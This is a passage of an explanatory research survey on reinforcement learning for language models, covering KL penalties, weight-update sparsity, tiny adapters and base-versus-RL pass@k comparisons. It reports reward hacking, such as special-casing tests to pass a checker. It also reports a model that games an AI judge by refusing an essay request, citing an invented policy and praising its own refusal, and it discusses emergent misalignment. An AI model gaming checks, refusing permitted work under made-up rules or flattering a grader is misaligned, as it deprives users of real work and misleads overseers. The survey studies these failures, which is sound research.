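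A model that always solved the problem honestly would be 18.4 nats from the reference policy, while one that always hacked would be only 9.2 nats away. Requiring full success with the least possible movement from the reference would therefore produce the hack.

Sampling makes the problem worse because, with groups of eight solutions, a hack appears in about one in 1,250 groups and an honest solution in about one in 12.5 million. Training would almost certainly have reinforced the hack many times before the model produced an honest solution.

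A stronger penalty suppresses hacks and honest solutions together. Keeping the hack rate near 1% would require a β of about 0.22, and at that value the success rate on an ordinary problem would rise only from 1% to about 50%. Improving the checker can be more effective. If it deducts just 0.1 from the reward for special-casing, honest solutions become 69% of successes at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, the same deduction still leaves more than 3,000 hacks for every honest solution. A weak penalty amplifies the effect of small differences in reward, whether the reward is right or wrong.

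These probabilities are invented, but the ordering is plausible for problems beyond a model's ability, since special-casing a few tests takes about the same effort regardless of difficulty. On easy problems the ordering reverses. If the reference solves a problem honestly 30% of the time and hacks it once in 10,000 attempts, only about one success in 3,000 is a hack, and reweighting doesn't change that proportion. The small-update argument is therefore stronger for tasks a model could already do reasonably often.

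### What keeps a model close without a penalty

Other parts of training also slow a model's movement away from its reference policy. They include on-policy sampling (training on the model's own responses), the clipping described earlier, and a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested why RL had moved their language model less than SFT did. RL differs from SFT in two ways that might explain this. It trains on the model's own responses, and it pushes probability away from wrong ones. To separate the two, they trained the model on chemistry questions by four methods:

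| Method | Whose responses? | Learns from wrong answers? | Movement in KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own | Yes | Small |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model's own | No | Small |
| SimPO | Other models' | Yes | Large |
| SFT | Another model's | No | Large |

The difference came from training on the model's own responses. 1–0 Reinforce imitates the model's correct answers and ignores the rest, yet it behaved much like GRPO. The data mattered more than the algorithm, since a model trained by SFT on the output of an RL-trained model matched the RL model's balance of new learning and forgetting.

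Internal representations followed the same pattern. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how the original and trained models related random Wikipedia paragraphs to one another, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The RL model scored 0.94, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. The paragraphs were unrelated to the training tasks, so this is some evidence that RL left other parts of the model in place.

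Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for pass-or-fail rewards. Keeping only the model's correct samples gives the fully successful distribution closest to the current model. An RL update moves the model a little toward that distribution, and the process then repeats. Under certain conditions, the model ends up at the successful policy closest to its starting point, even with no penalty in the objective. One condition concerns the shape of the set of policies the model can represent, and they acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet it. They also leave open whether the pattern holds at frontier scale, or when the training samples come from an outdated copy of the model.

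Even if the theorem held exactly, it would not rule out the hacking in the example. Training would end at the optimal policy under a very weak KL penalty, which is the reference policy with its failures removed. On the hard coding problem, that policy hacks 99.99% of the time.

Older experiments also suggest that RL can move a model further from its starting point than an improvement requires. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared RL with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and a reward model picks the best. Choosing from 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the initial model, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 10. RL used far more KL for the same improvement. The RL algorithm was PPO, the forerunner of GRPO, and most of the runs had no KL penalty. KL from the initial model grew roughly with the square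 of the number of training steps.

That was with PPO, which limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version of itself. Gao and colleagues say this limit makes the total distance grow much more slowly.

### Where trained models depart from the formula

Real training runs don't always reach the best policy. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) directly tested the prediction that equally rewarded answers keep their proportions. They built a model that answered database questions in several styles, then trained it by RL with the standard KL penalty. The model ended up using a single style.

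Some styles may have been slightly more accurate, and the formula would allow for a shift toward them. But the penalty would also have done little to prevent an accidental shift. Abandoning one of two equally common styles adds only 0.69 nats of KL divergence, as with the invented Model A earlier. At β = 0.01, that is a penalty of 0.007 points of reward, which random variation between batches could easily exceed. Once a style becomes more common, it supplies more of the samples, and so more of the successes that training reinforces.

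The standard direction of the KL penalty is a poor safeguard against losing old behavior. Li and colleagues also found that models trained with the standard penalty, or with none, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. On tasks unlike the training data, the penalized model did worse than the unpenalized ones when allowed many attempts. When they reversed the direction of the KL term, so that it penalized the model for losing the reference's responses, the model kept several styles.

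A penalty can also miss changes because it covers only the model's responses to training prompts. During GRPO training, Zhou and colleagues also tracked the probability that the model assigned to the training questions themselves. KL on the responses stayed nearly flat, while KL on the questions rose steadily. This drift isn't misbehavior in itself, since reasoning models aren't asked to write the questions, but it shows that a model can keep changing in other ways while the KL curve in its training log stays flat.

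### Penalties and over-optimization

If a KL penalty reliably kept models close to human-like behavior, it should at least prevent over-optimization, in which a model's score keeps rising while the quality the score is meant to track falls. Gao and colleagues studied this in a setting where they could measure both the score and the quality. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" in place of human judgment. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold-standard model, then optimized language models against the proxies.

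The gold score first rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ as constants that depend on the proxy, the gold score under RL followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

By this formula, the whole gain disappears once the KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies delayed the decline.

Adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score a model reached at a given distance from its reference policy. It just made the model stop moving earlier, much as ending the run early would have. The penalized models did earn more proxy reward at a given distance, so the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

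Later work mostly extended the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proposed a new law that accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from. Under that law, real performance can still level off or fall once KL from the reference exceeds a certain amount.

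Liu and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of the penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to imitate the scores, from 0 to 9, that gpt-oss-120b gave to responses. The larger model served as the gold standard. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by GRPO against the smaller judge, with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five runs showed similar reward hacking, with high scores from the training judge and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b. The test covered one model and one judge, and a much larger β might have prevented the hacking by preventing most of the learning. Still, GRPO measures reward in standard deviations, so even at β = 0.1 an improvement of one standard deviation offsets 10 nats of KL divergence, which is more than the hack in the coding example needed.

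In another run, which had no KL penalty, the judge reasoned before giving its score. The Llama model's scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly. Liu and colleagues read 100 of the model's outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. When asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, for example, the model refused, cited an invented policy against writing essays, and praised its own refusal in a note. gpt-oss-120b rated such answers highly. On-policy sampling and clipping, both used throughout the run, did not keep the model from a strategy that its starting version would presumably almost never have used on an essay request.

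Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the problem would get worse with more capable systems. A base model predicts what people would write, and in an unfamiliar situation it must give some probability to many possibilities, including bad ones. Choosing a bad one then adds few nats to the KL divergence, so a capable RL agent could exploit these possibilities while staying formally close to the base model. Their proof concerns idealized predictors, and they say that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, though they found signs of the effect when they fine-tuned a language model with RL. They propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

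## Why do so few weights seem to change, and does it matter?

Even without a KL penalty, RL often leaves most of a model's stored weights exactly as they were. Rounding explains much of this. RL makes small changes to nearly every weight, but developers usually store weights in a format with too few digits to record most of them. The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much behavior changes, because training only a few parameters can greatly change what a model does.

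### How many weights stay the same

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten published models with the versions their developers had started from. The developers had used seven training algorithms, including GRPO and PPO. Training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps, 86% were unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

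"RL" is a broad label here, since only four of the ten models learned from responses they wrote during training. The others learned from fixed sets of responses, through methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

The changed weights were spread across the network, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix of every layer. The updates also had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, where rank is the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts. This evidence suggests that RL made scattered changes with no simple common pattern.

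The same weights tended to change in different runs. Two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed about 37% of the weights. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the data, the seed and the algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, and 33% of those that changed in the second also changed in the first. Chance would produce 23% and 13%.

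KL penalties explained almost none of the sparsity in weight changes. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8% of its weights stayed unchanged with a penalty and 68.8% without one. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, also had little effect. The source of the training data mattered far more. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a model moves less in KL divergence when it learns from its own samples.

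### How rounding hides an update

The usual storage format, bf16, uses 16 bits per number and keeps only two or three significant digits. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Suppose a weight is 0.01171875, which is about the median size in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

1. This weight lies between 0.0078125 and 0.015625, two neighboring powers of two. Dividing that interval by 128 gives a gap of about 0.000061, so the next value that bf16 can store is about 0.01177979.
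2. Adam, the standard optimizer, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.000003, the new value is 0.01172175.
3. Bf16 can't store that number, so the computer rounds it to the nearest value it can store, which is the original 0.01171875. The update has disappeared.

The weight has to move by more than half the gap, about 0.0000305, to round to the next value. If the computer stores only the bf16 value, it discards each small update and the weight never moves. Most developers avoid this by keeping a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, FP32, where small updates add up. After eleven steps in the same direction, the bf16 value changes to the next one. A weight ten times as large would need 82 steps, because the gaps widen as numbers grow. If the updates keep changing direction, the bf16 value may never change.

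Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that nearly all weights receive a training signal, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues had concluded that about 70% of the weights in one run were never touched. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with up to 7 billion parameters by GRPO on mathematics. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, which the optimizer uses to set the direction of a weight's update, yet about 99% of the bf16 values did not change. Learning rates above roughly 0.000005 made training unstable, so RL developers tend to work in the range where rounding hides most updates.

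SFT usually runs at higher learning rates, which may explain part of the contrast between SFT and RL. Fine-tuning without RL can look just as sparse under the same conditions. In a first round of fine-tuning runs for *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) stored the weights in BF16, and 77% to 98% of them never changed. In the final runs, on instructions, Wikipedia articles, code and preferences, Altaf kept the weights in FP32, and at most about 0.001% of them stayed the same.

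Rounding also weakens the finding about rank. A matrix of pure noise reaches 99.6% of full rank by a simple count of directions, so a figure near 100% doesn't show that an update is complex. Altaf examined the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and found that 52% of the update's entries were exactly zero and only 3% of its directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

A model that runs in bf16 uses rounded weights, so a change that rounding hides has no effect on its next output. Mukherjee and colleagues retrained two models while freezing every weight that had stayed the same the first time, and the results matched or beat full training on every test. But sparsity depends heavily on the storage format. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training entirely in FP32 mostly removed the sparsity but did not improve performance. The same training could therefore change a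 small share of the weights or nearly all of them, with little difference in what the model can do.

### Where the updates go

Rounding can't fully explain why different runs change the same weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, call sparsity a surface artifact of a bias in where RL places its updates. They first corrected the count. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated any change of up to 0.00001 as no change, which hides real differences between very small weights. The numbers 0.000001 and 0.000002 would count as equal, though bf16 has more than 100 values between them. Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical:

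| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | RL | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NVIDIA's ProRL, version 2 | RL | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | RL | 68.3% |

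Across all the models studied, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. RL still changed fewer weights than SFT, but in several RL models it changed about half the weights or more. DeepScaleR's behavior differed greatly from the assistant's but little from that of the distilled model it started from. Its weights follow the same pattern, since distillation changed 97% of them and RL then changed 46%.

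Zhu and colleagues explain the bias with three "gates" that each update passes through.

**The KL anchor.** On-policy sampling and clipping keep each RL step small, even without a KL penalty. If a step changes the outputs by at most $K$ nats, the change in the weights, $\Delta$, satisfies approximately

$$\|\Delta\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the KL divergence grows as the weights move. The bound applies to each step, not to the whole run.

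**Model geometry.** Pretraining gives each weight matrix a few strong "principal directions" to which the output is especially sensitive. Zhu and colleagues argue that a step with a small KL budget will mostly change the weights in other directions, where the curvature is low. The formula allows the largest weight changes in these low-curvature directions.

**Precision.** Bf16 rounding then hides the smallest changes, which makes the bias look like sparsity.

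Several experiments support this account. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity, as expected from the third gate. In five RL models trained from the same starting point on different data, the changed weights formed similar stripes across the matrices. RL also rotated the principal directions much less than SFT did. Zhu and colleagues closely reproduced full RL by training only the weights outside the principal set and the smallest weights, which together make up about 70% of the parameters. Training only the principal weights worked worst.

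They also rotated or reordered weights inside two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing its output, then trained it. In those layers, the positions of the changed weights overlapped with those from an unmodified run only at the level of chance, while in the other layers the overlap stayed high. The location of the updates therefore depends on how pretraining arranged the weights. The experiment is weaker evidence that curvature steers the updates, because reordering weights would move the changed positions even if RL made equivalent changes. RL also changed small weights more often than chance and principal weights less often, but this is hard to separate from rounding, because bf16 hides fewer changes in small weights than in large ones.

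A newer explanation connects location to sensitivity more directly. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, use the Fisher information $F_i$, which measures how sensitive the model's own responses are to weight $i$. They prove that the expected gradient $g_i$ on that weight satisfies

$$|g_i|\le\sigma\sqrt{F_i}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt, at most 0.5 for a reward of 0 or 1. A weight that barely affects the responses therefore gets only a small push.

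Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by choosing the weights with the highest Fisher information before training and freezing the rest. Training 0.1% of the weights, about 1.7 million, preserved 85% of the gain from full RL, and training 5% preserved almost 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse. This result weakens the small-update argument, because the model's outputs are unusually sensitive to the few weights that produce most of the gain. It also seems to conflict with the claim that RL avoids sensitive directions. Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a stand-in for curvature, which took too much compute to measure directly, and this may explain some of the disagreement.

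Two runs that change the same weights may not learn the same thing. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared pairs of RL models layer by layer and found that their updates were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions.

### What thirteen parameters can do

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the update as small as they could. They started from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Their version, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix $W$ to

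$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ contain the strongest directions of $W$, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with these results:

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
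|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters in bf16 take up 26 bytes, whereas SFT needed at least a million parameters to work well. Morris and colleagues suggest that under SFT a model has to fit every detail of its examples, relevant or not, while the reward in RL indicates which details matter. They also note that their SFT examples did not come from the model itself, which could account for some of the difference.

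The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In a second set of experiments, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters, a gain of less than 4 points. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore come from learning to present an answer. The improvement on harder tests is more convincing. Accuracy rose from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH500 and from 3.3% to 16% on AIME 2024. The average across six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, which is about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

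These results support the view that the ability was already present, because thirteen numbers can't encode much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. The Llama models they tested needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for similar performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

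But the same results show that 26 bytes can greatly change what a model does. If a small adjustment can bring out careful reasoning, another might bring out other behavior that pretraining left in the model. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to approach their best performance, so such adjustments might become easier as models grow.

TinyLoRA also shows that an update can be small in different ways. Its 13 numbers shift whole weight matrices, so in exact arithmetic they could change billions of weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found updates that changed few weights but had nearly full rank, whereas TinyLoRA's updates have very low rank but can change almost every weight. Both kinds improve mathematical reasoning.

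### Can so small an update change a disposition?

Mathematics tests can't show whether a tiny update can alter a model's honesty or goodwill, but research on emergent misalignment offers some evidence. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving reckless advice, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced this effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the simplest kind.

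A rank-1 adapter adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which re-examines how robust emergent misalignment is, uses this method to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on examples of risky financial advice. One such adapter leaves more than 99% of the model's 14 billion weights unchanged. By Mukherjee and colleagues' measure, the misaligned model would look closer to its starting point than any of their RL models.

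The number of trained parameters can also be a poor measure of how much the model changes. In the single-adapter setup, a scaling factor of 256 multiplies the adapter's contribution, so the few trained parameters can have a large effect.

These experiments show that a rank-1 adapter can hold a broad change in a model's behavior. *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, found that such adapters can match full training in RL. An update with enough capacity for what a model learns in RL can therefore also hold a new disposition, and whether it does depends on what the training rewarded. The experiments used SFT, so they don't show that RL on mathematics or code would make a model misaligned, though researchers have also found emergent misalignment after RL.

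### What a count of changed weights can support

Because so few bf16 values change, Miahi and Belilovsky can send only the changed ones from the computers that train a model to the computers that generate its responses. This reduces the data sent by a factor of more than 100 and still reproduces the model exactly. A high share of unchanged weights may also suggest that a developer used a low learning rate and trained the model on responses close to its own.

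Weight changes are much weaker evidence for the small-update argument, because updates of the same size can affect a model very differently. Altaf took the base version of Qwen3-0.6B and added random changes of the same size as those its developers had made in post-training. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the developers' own changes produced an assistant that scored 64.5%.

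Two updates can also look almost identical when only one captures anything about what people prefer. Altaf trained a small Qwen model by DPO on 10,000 pairs of responses, then again with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in a random half of the pairs. The two updates had the same size and nearly the same shape, and their main directions overlapped about as much as those of two ordinary DPO runs. On new pairs, the first model favored the preferred response 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is no better than chance.

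## Can base models already solve what their RL-trained versions solve?

Given enough attempts, base models can solve most of the mathematics and coding problems that their RL-trained versions solve, and sometimes a few more. This supports the view that RL mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. But the evidence comes from small or open models, and in several experiments RL added something that repeated sampling from the base model did not.

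### Counting attempts with pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a benchmark. Drawing exactly k answers and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

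$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If a model gives four answers, one of them correct, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct answer, so the estimate is 50%. Substituting the observed success rate of 25% for p in $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 44%, and this shortcut underestimates on average.

A hypothetical benchmark of two problems shows how an RL-trained model can score higher than its base model at k = 1 but lower at k = 256. The base model solves the easier problem on 20% of attempts and the harder one on 2%. After RL, it solves the easier problem on 90% of attempts but the harder one on only 0.01%.

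| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 32 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51% |

RL quadrupled the score on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes the RL-trained model at nine attempts because it eventually finds a solution to the harder problem by chance. The RL-trained model could also solve that problem, but it would need about 7,000 attempts for a 50% chance of doing so. A test with 256 attempts therefore can't show whether RL has removed the ability to solve a problem or only made success very rare.

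### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, each paired with a version that the SimpleRL project had trained with GRPO. They added two stronger RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They tested the models on six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and allowed up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested two coding models and a model that solves geometry problems from images.

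The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On MATH500, with 128 attempts, 18 problems were solvable only before RL and 5 only after it.

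To see how the gap develops, they trained Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | New competition problems, pass@1 | New competition problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

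Single-attempt accuracy on the new competition problems nearly tripled, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by five percentage points. The MATH500 results fit this pattern less well. At k = 256, models trained with the six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared all scored between 96.4% and 97.4%, slightly above the base model.

More recent base models need more attempts to catch up with their RL-trained versions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and tested them on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Both RL-trained models were still ahead at 128 attempts. At 256, the 4B models were almost level, at 61.4% after RL and 61.6% before, and the 8B base model led by 1.5 points.

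### Are the RL model's solutions likely under the base model?

Solving the same problems doesn't prove that two models solve them in the same way. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how surprising the RL model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln Q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $Q$ is the base model and $T$ is the length of the solution. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, each token was about as hard for the base model to predict as a coin toss. The RL model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, and their perplexity dropped further as training went on. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL concentrates the model's output on reasoning the base model was already likely to produce.

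This comparison used only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can hide a rare but decisive step. A single token with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1.4%, but the base model would almost never write that solution.

By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained by distillation on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues plotted. They take this to mean that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher, while RL trains it only on its own attempts.

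*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to knowledge. The researchers distilled a small model using only the teacher's answers to questions that the small model could already sometimes solve. This raised its accuracy but did not widen the range of problems it could solve. DeepSeek's distilled model, trained on about 800,000 responses, improved in both accuracy and range.

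### Why RL loses some problems

Pure reweighting can't explain the crossing curves. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, the success rate rises on every problem the reference policy sometimes solves, so the RL-trained model would be ahead at every k. If the base model overtakes it, training must have lowered the success rate on some problems.

This may happen because, in GRPO, a group of answers that are all right or all wrong provides no learning signal. In the invented benchmark, all eight answers are initially wrong in 17% of groups on the easier problem and 85% of groups on the harder one, so most updates come from the easier problem. Because both problems share the same weights, these updates can make correct answers to the harder one even rarer.

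Kim and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after RL. The average success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on training questions that the base model had solved 65 to 128 times, but by only 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times. Among test questions that the base model had solved one to four times, there were 17% that the RL-trained model solved in none of its 256 attempts.

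RL also makes a model's answers more alike. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 answers from the base model had an average of 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters), while 16 from the RL-trained model had 3.2, and most of those 16 began with "Alright, I have this problem". Yue and colleagues tried to restore variety by sampling from the RL-trained model at a higher temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A weak KL penalty made pass@128 much worse, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that the standard penalty does little to preserve old behavior.

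### Getting similar results without RL

If RL only sharpens a model's existing distribution, a better way of sampling from the base model should work as well as RL. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw each response $y$ with probability proportional to $Q(y)^{\alpha}$, where $Q(y)$ is its probability under the base model. They used α = 4, so a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

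Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model starts an answer with "First" 40% of the time, always followed by the same continuation, and with "Let" 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely continuations. With α = 4, power sampling picks "First" 84% of the time because that answer is the most likely as a whole. Sampling at the corresponding temperature picks "First" only 16% of the time.

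Nobody can compute the power distribution over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate it:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The algorithm keeps or rejects the new version by a random rule that favors text with a higher probability under the base model.
4. After ten such attempts, the model moves on to the next block.

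This takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but no training, reward or answer key. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, with an RL version trained on mathematics for comparison, were:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
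| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Power sampling came close to RL on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the RL run had not targeted. Much of the gain came from low temperature alone. With a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling scored slightly below GRPO on MATH500 at one attempt but overtook it when Karan and Du allowed more attempts, so it avoided GRPO's loss of variety. Some of their RL baselines were weak, though. GRPO raised Phi-3.5-mini's MATH500 score by less than one point.

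Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on harder problems, from AIME 2024 and 2025, with two Qwen3 base models and found no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling. The RL-trained models scored roughly 6 to 14 points higher. Power sampling also raised the share of responses that reached no final answer within the 8,192-token limit from 12% to 22%. Newer samplers, such as the one in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), rewrite from points where the model is uncertain instead of from random points, and may do better.

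Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, argue that RL solves a problem of "sparse policy selection". In four pairs of models, RL changed the preferred next token at 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain, and the new choice was nearly always among the base model's top five. When the base model wrote the answers but took the RL model's token at every such disagreement, it matched the RL model's accuracy exactly. This was almost guaranteed, since both models always chose their most likely token and the procedure replaced almost every token on which they differed. A more informative test used the RL model's choices only where the base model's uncertainty was high. This still recovered much of the accuracy gain, and all of it for one pair.

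They then built a cheap substitute for RL called ReasonMaxxer. The base model writes 20 solutions to each of 150 problems, and the method keeps 50 problems that have both right and wrong solutions. At the uncertain positions, training makes the tokens in right solutions more probable and those in wrong solutions less probable. Elsewhere, a KL term keeps the model's predictions close to the base model's. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.2% after this training, which cost about $5. Two RL-trained versions averaged 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300.

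Akgül and colleagues' method resembles a single round of RL on a fixed batch, although they call it RL-free. It scores answers as right or wrong and weights them with the same advantage formula as GRPO. Its success is good evidence that 1,000 of the model's own attempts contain most of what it learns in these RL runs, but doesn't show that rewards are unnecessary.

Learning from wrong answers seems to matter. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to imitate only its own correct solutions, and its accuracy on new problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. RL raised it to 74.8%, and training the base model to imitate the RL-trained model's correct solutions raised it to 74.2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that RL had produced good solutions that were absent from the base model's output. Those solutions could also have been present but too rare to appear among the few that the base model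 learned from.

### Learning when to use a reasoning step

If the base model already has the steps of good reasoning, RL may teach it when to use them. Part of this can be simply learning how to start an answer. In *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Zhao and colleagues significantly improved mathematical accuracy by optimizing only the first few tokens of each solution (for example, 32) and leaving the rest to the original model. Zhang and colleagues recovered 35% of the gain from RL by making Qwen3-4B-Base start every answer with "Alright".

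When a model writes words like "Wait" matters more than the words themselves. The RL-trained model in that experiment wrote "Wait" about six times per response, often before checking its work. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%. When the base model instead used the RL model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time, its accuracy rose to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%.

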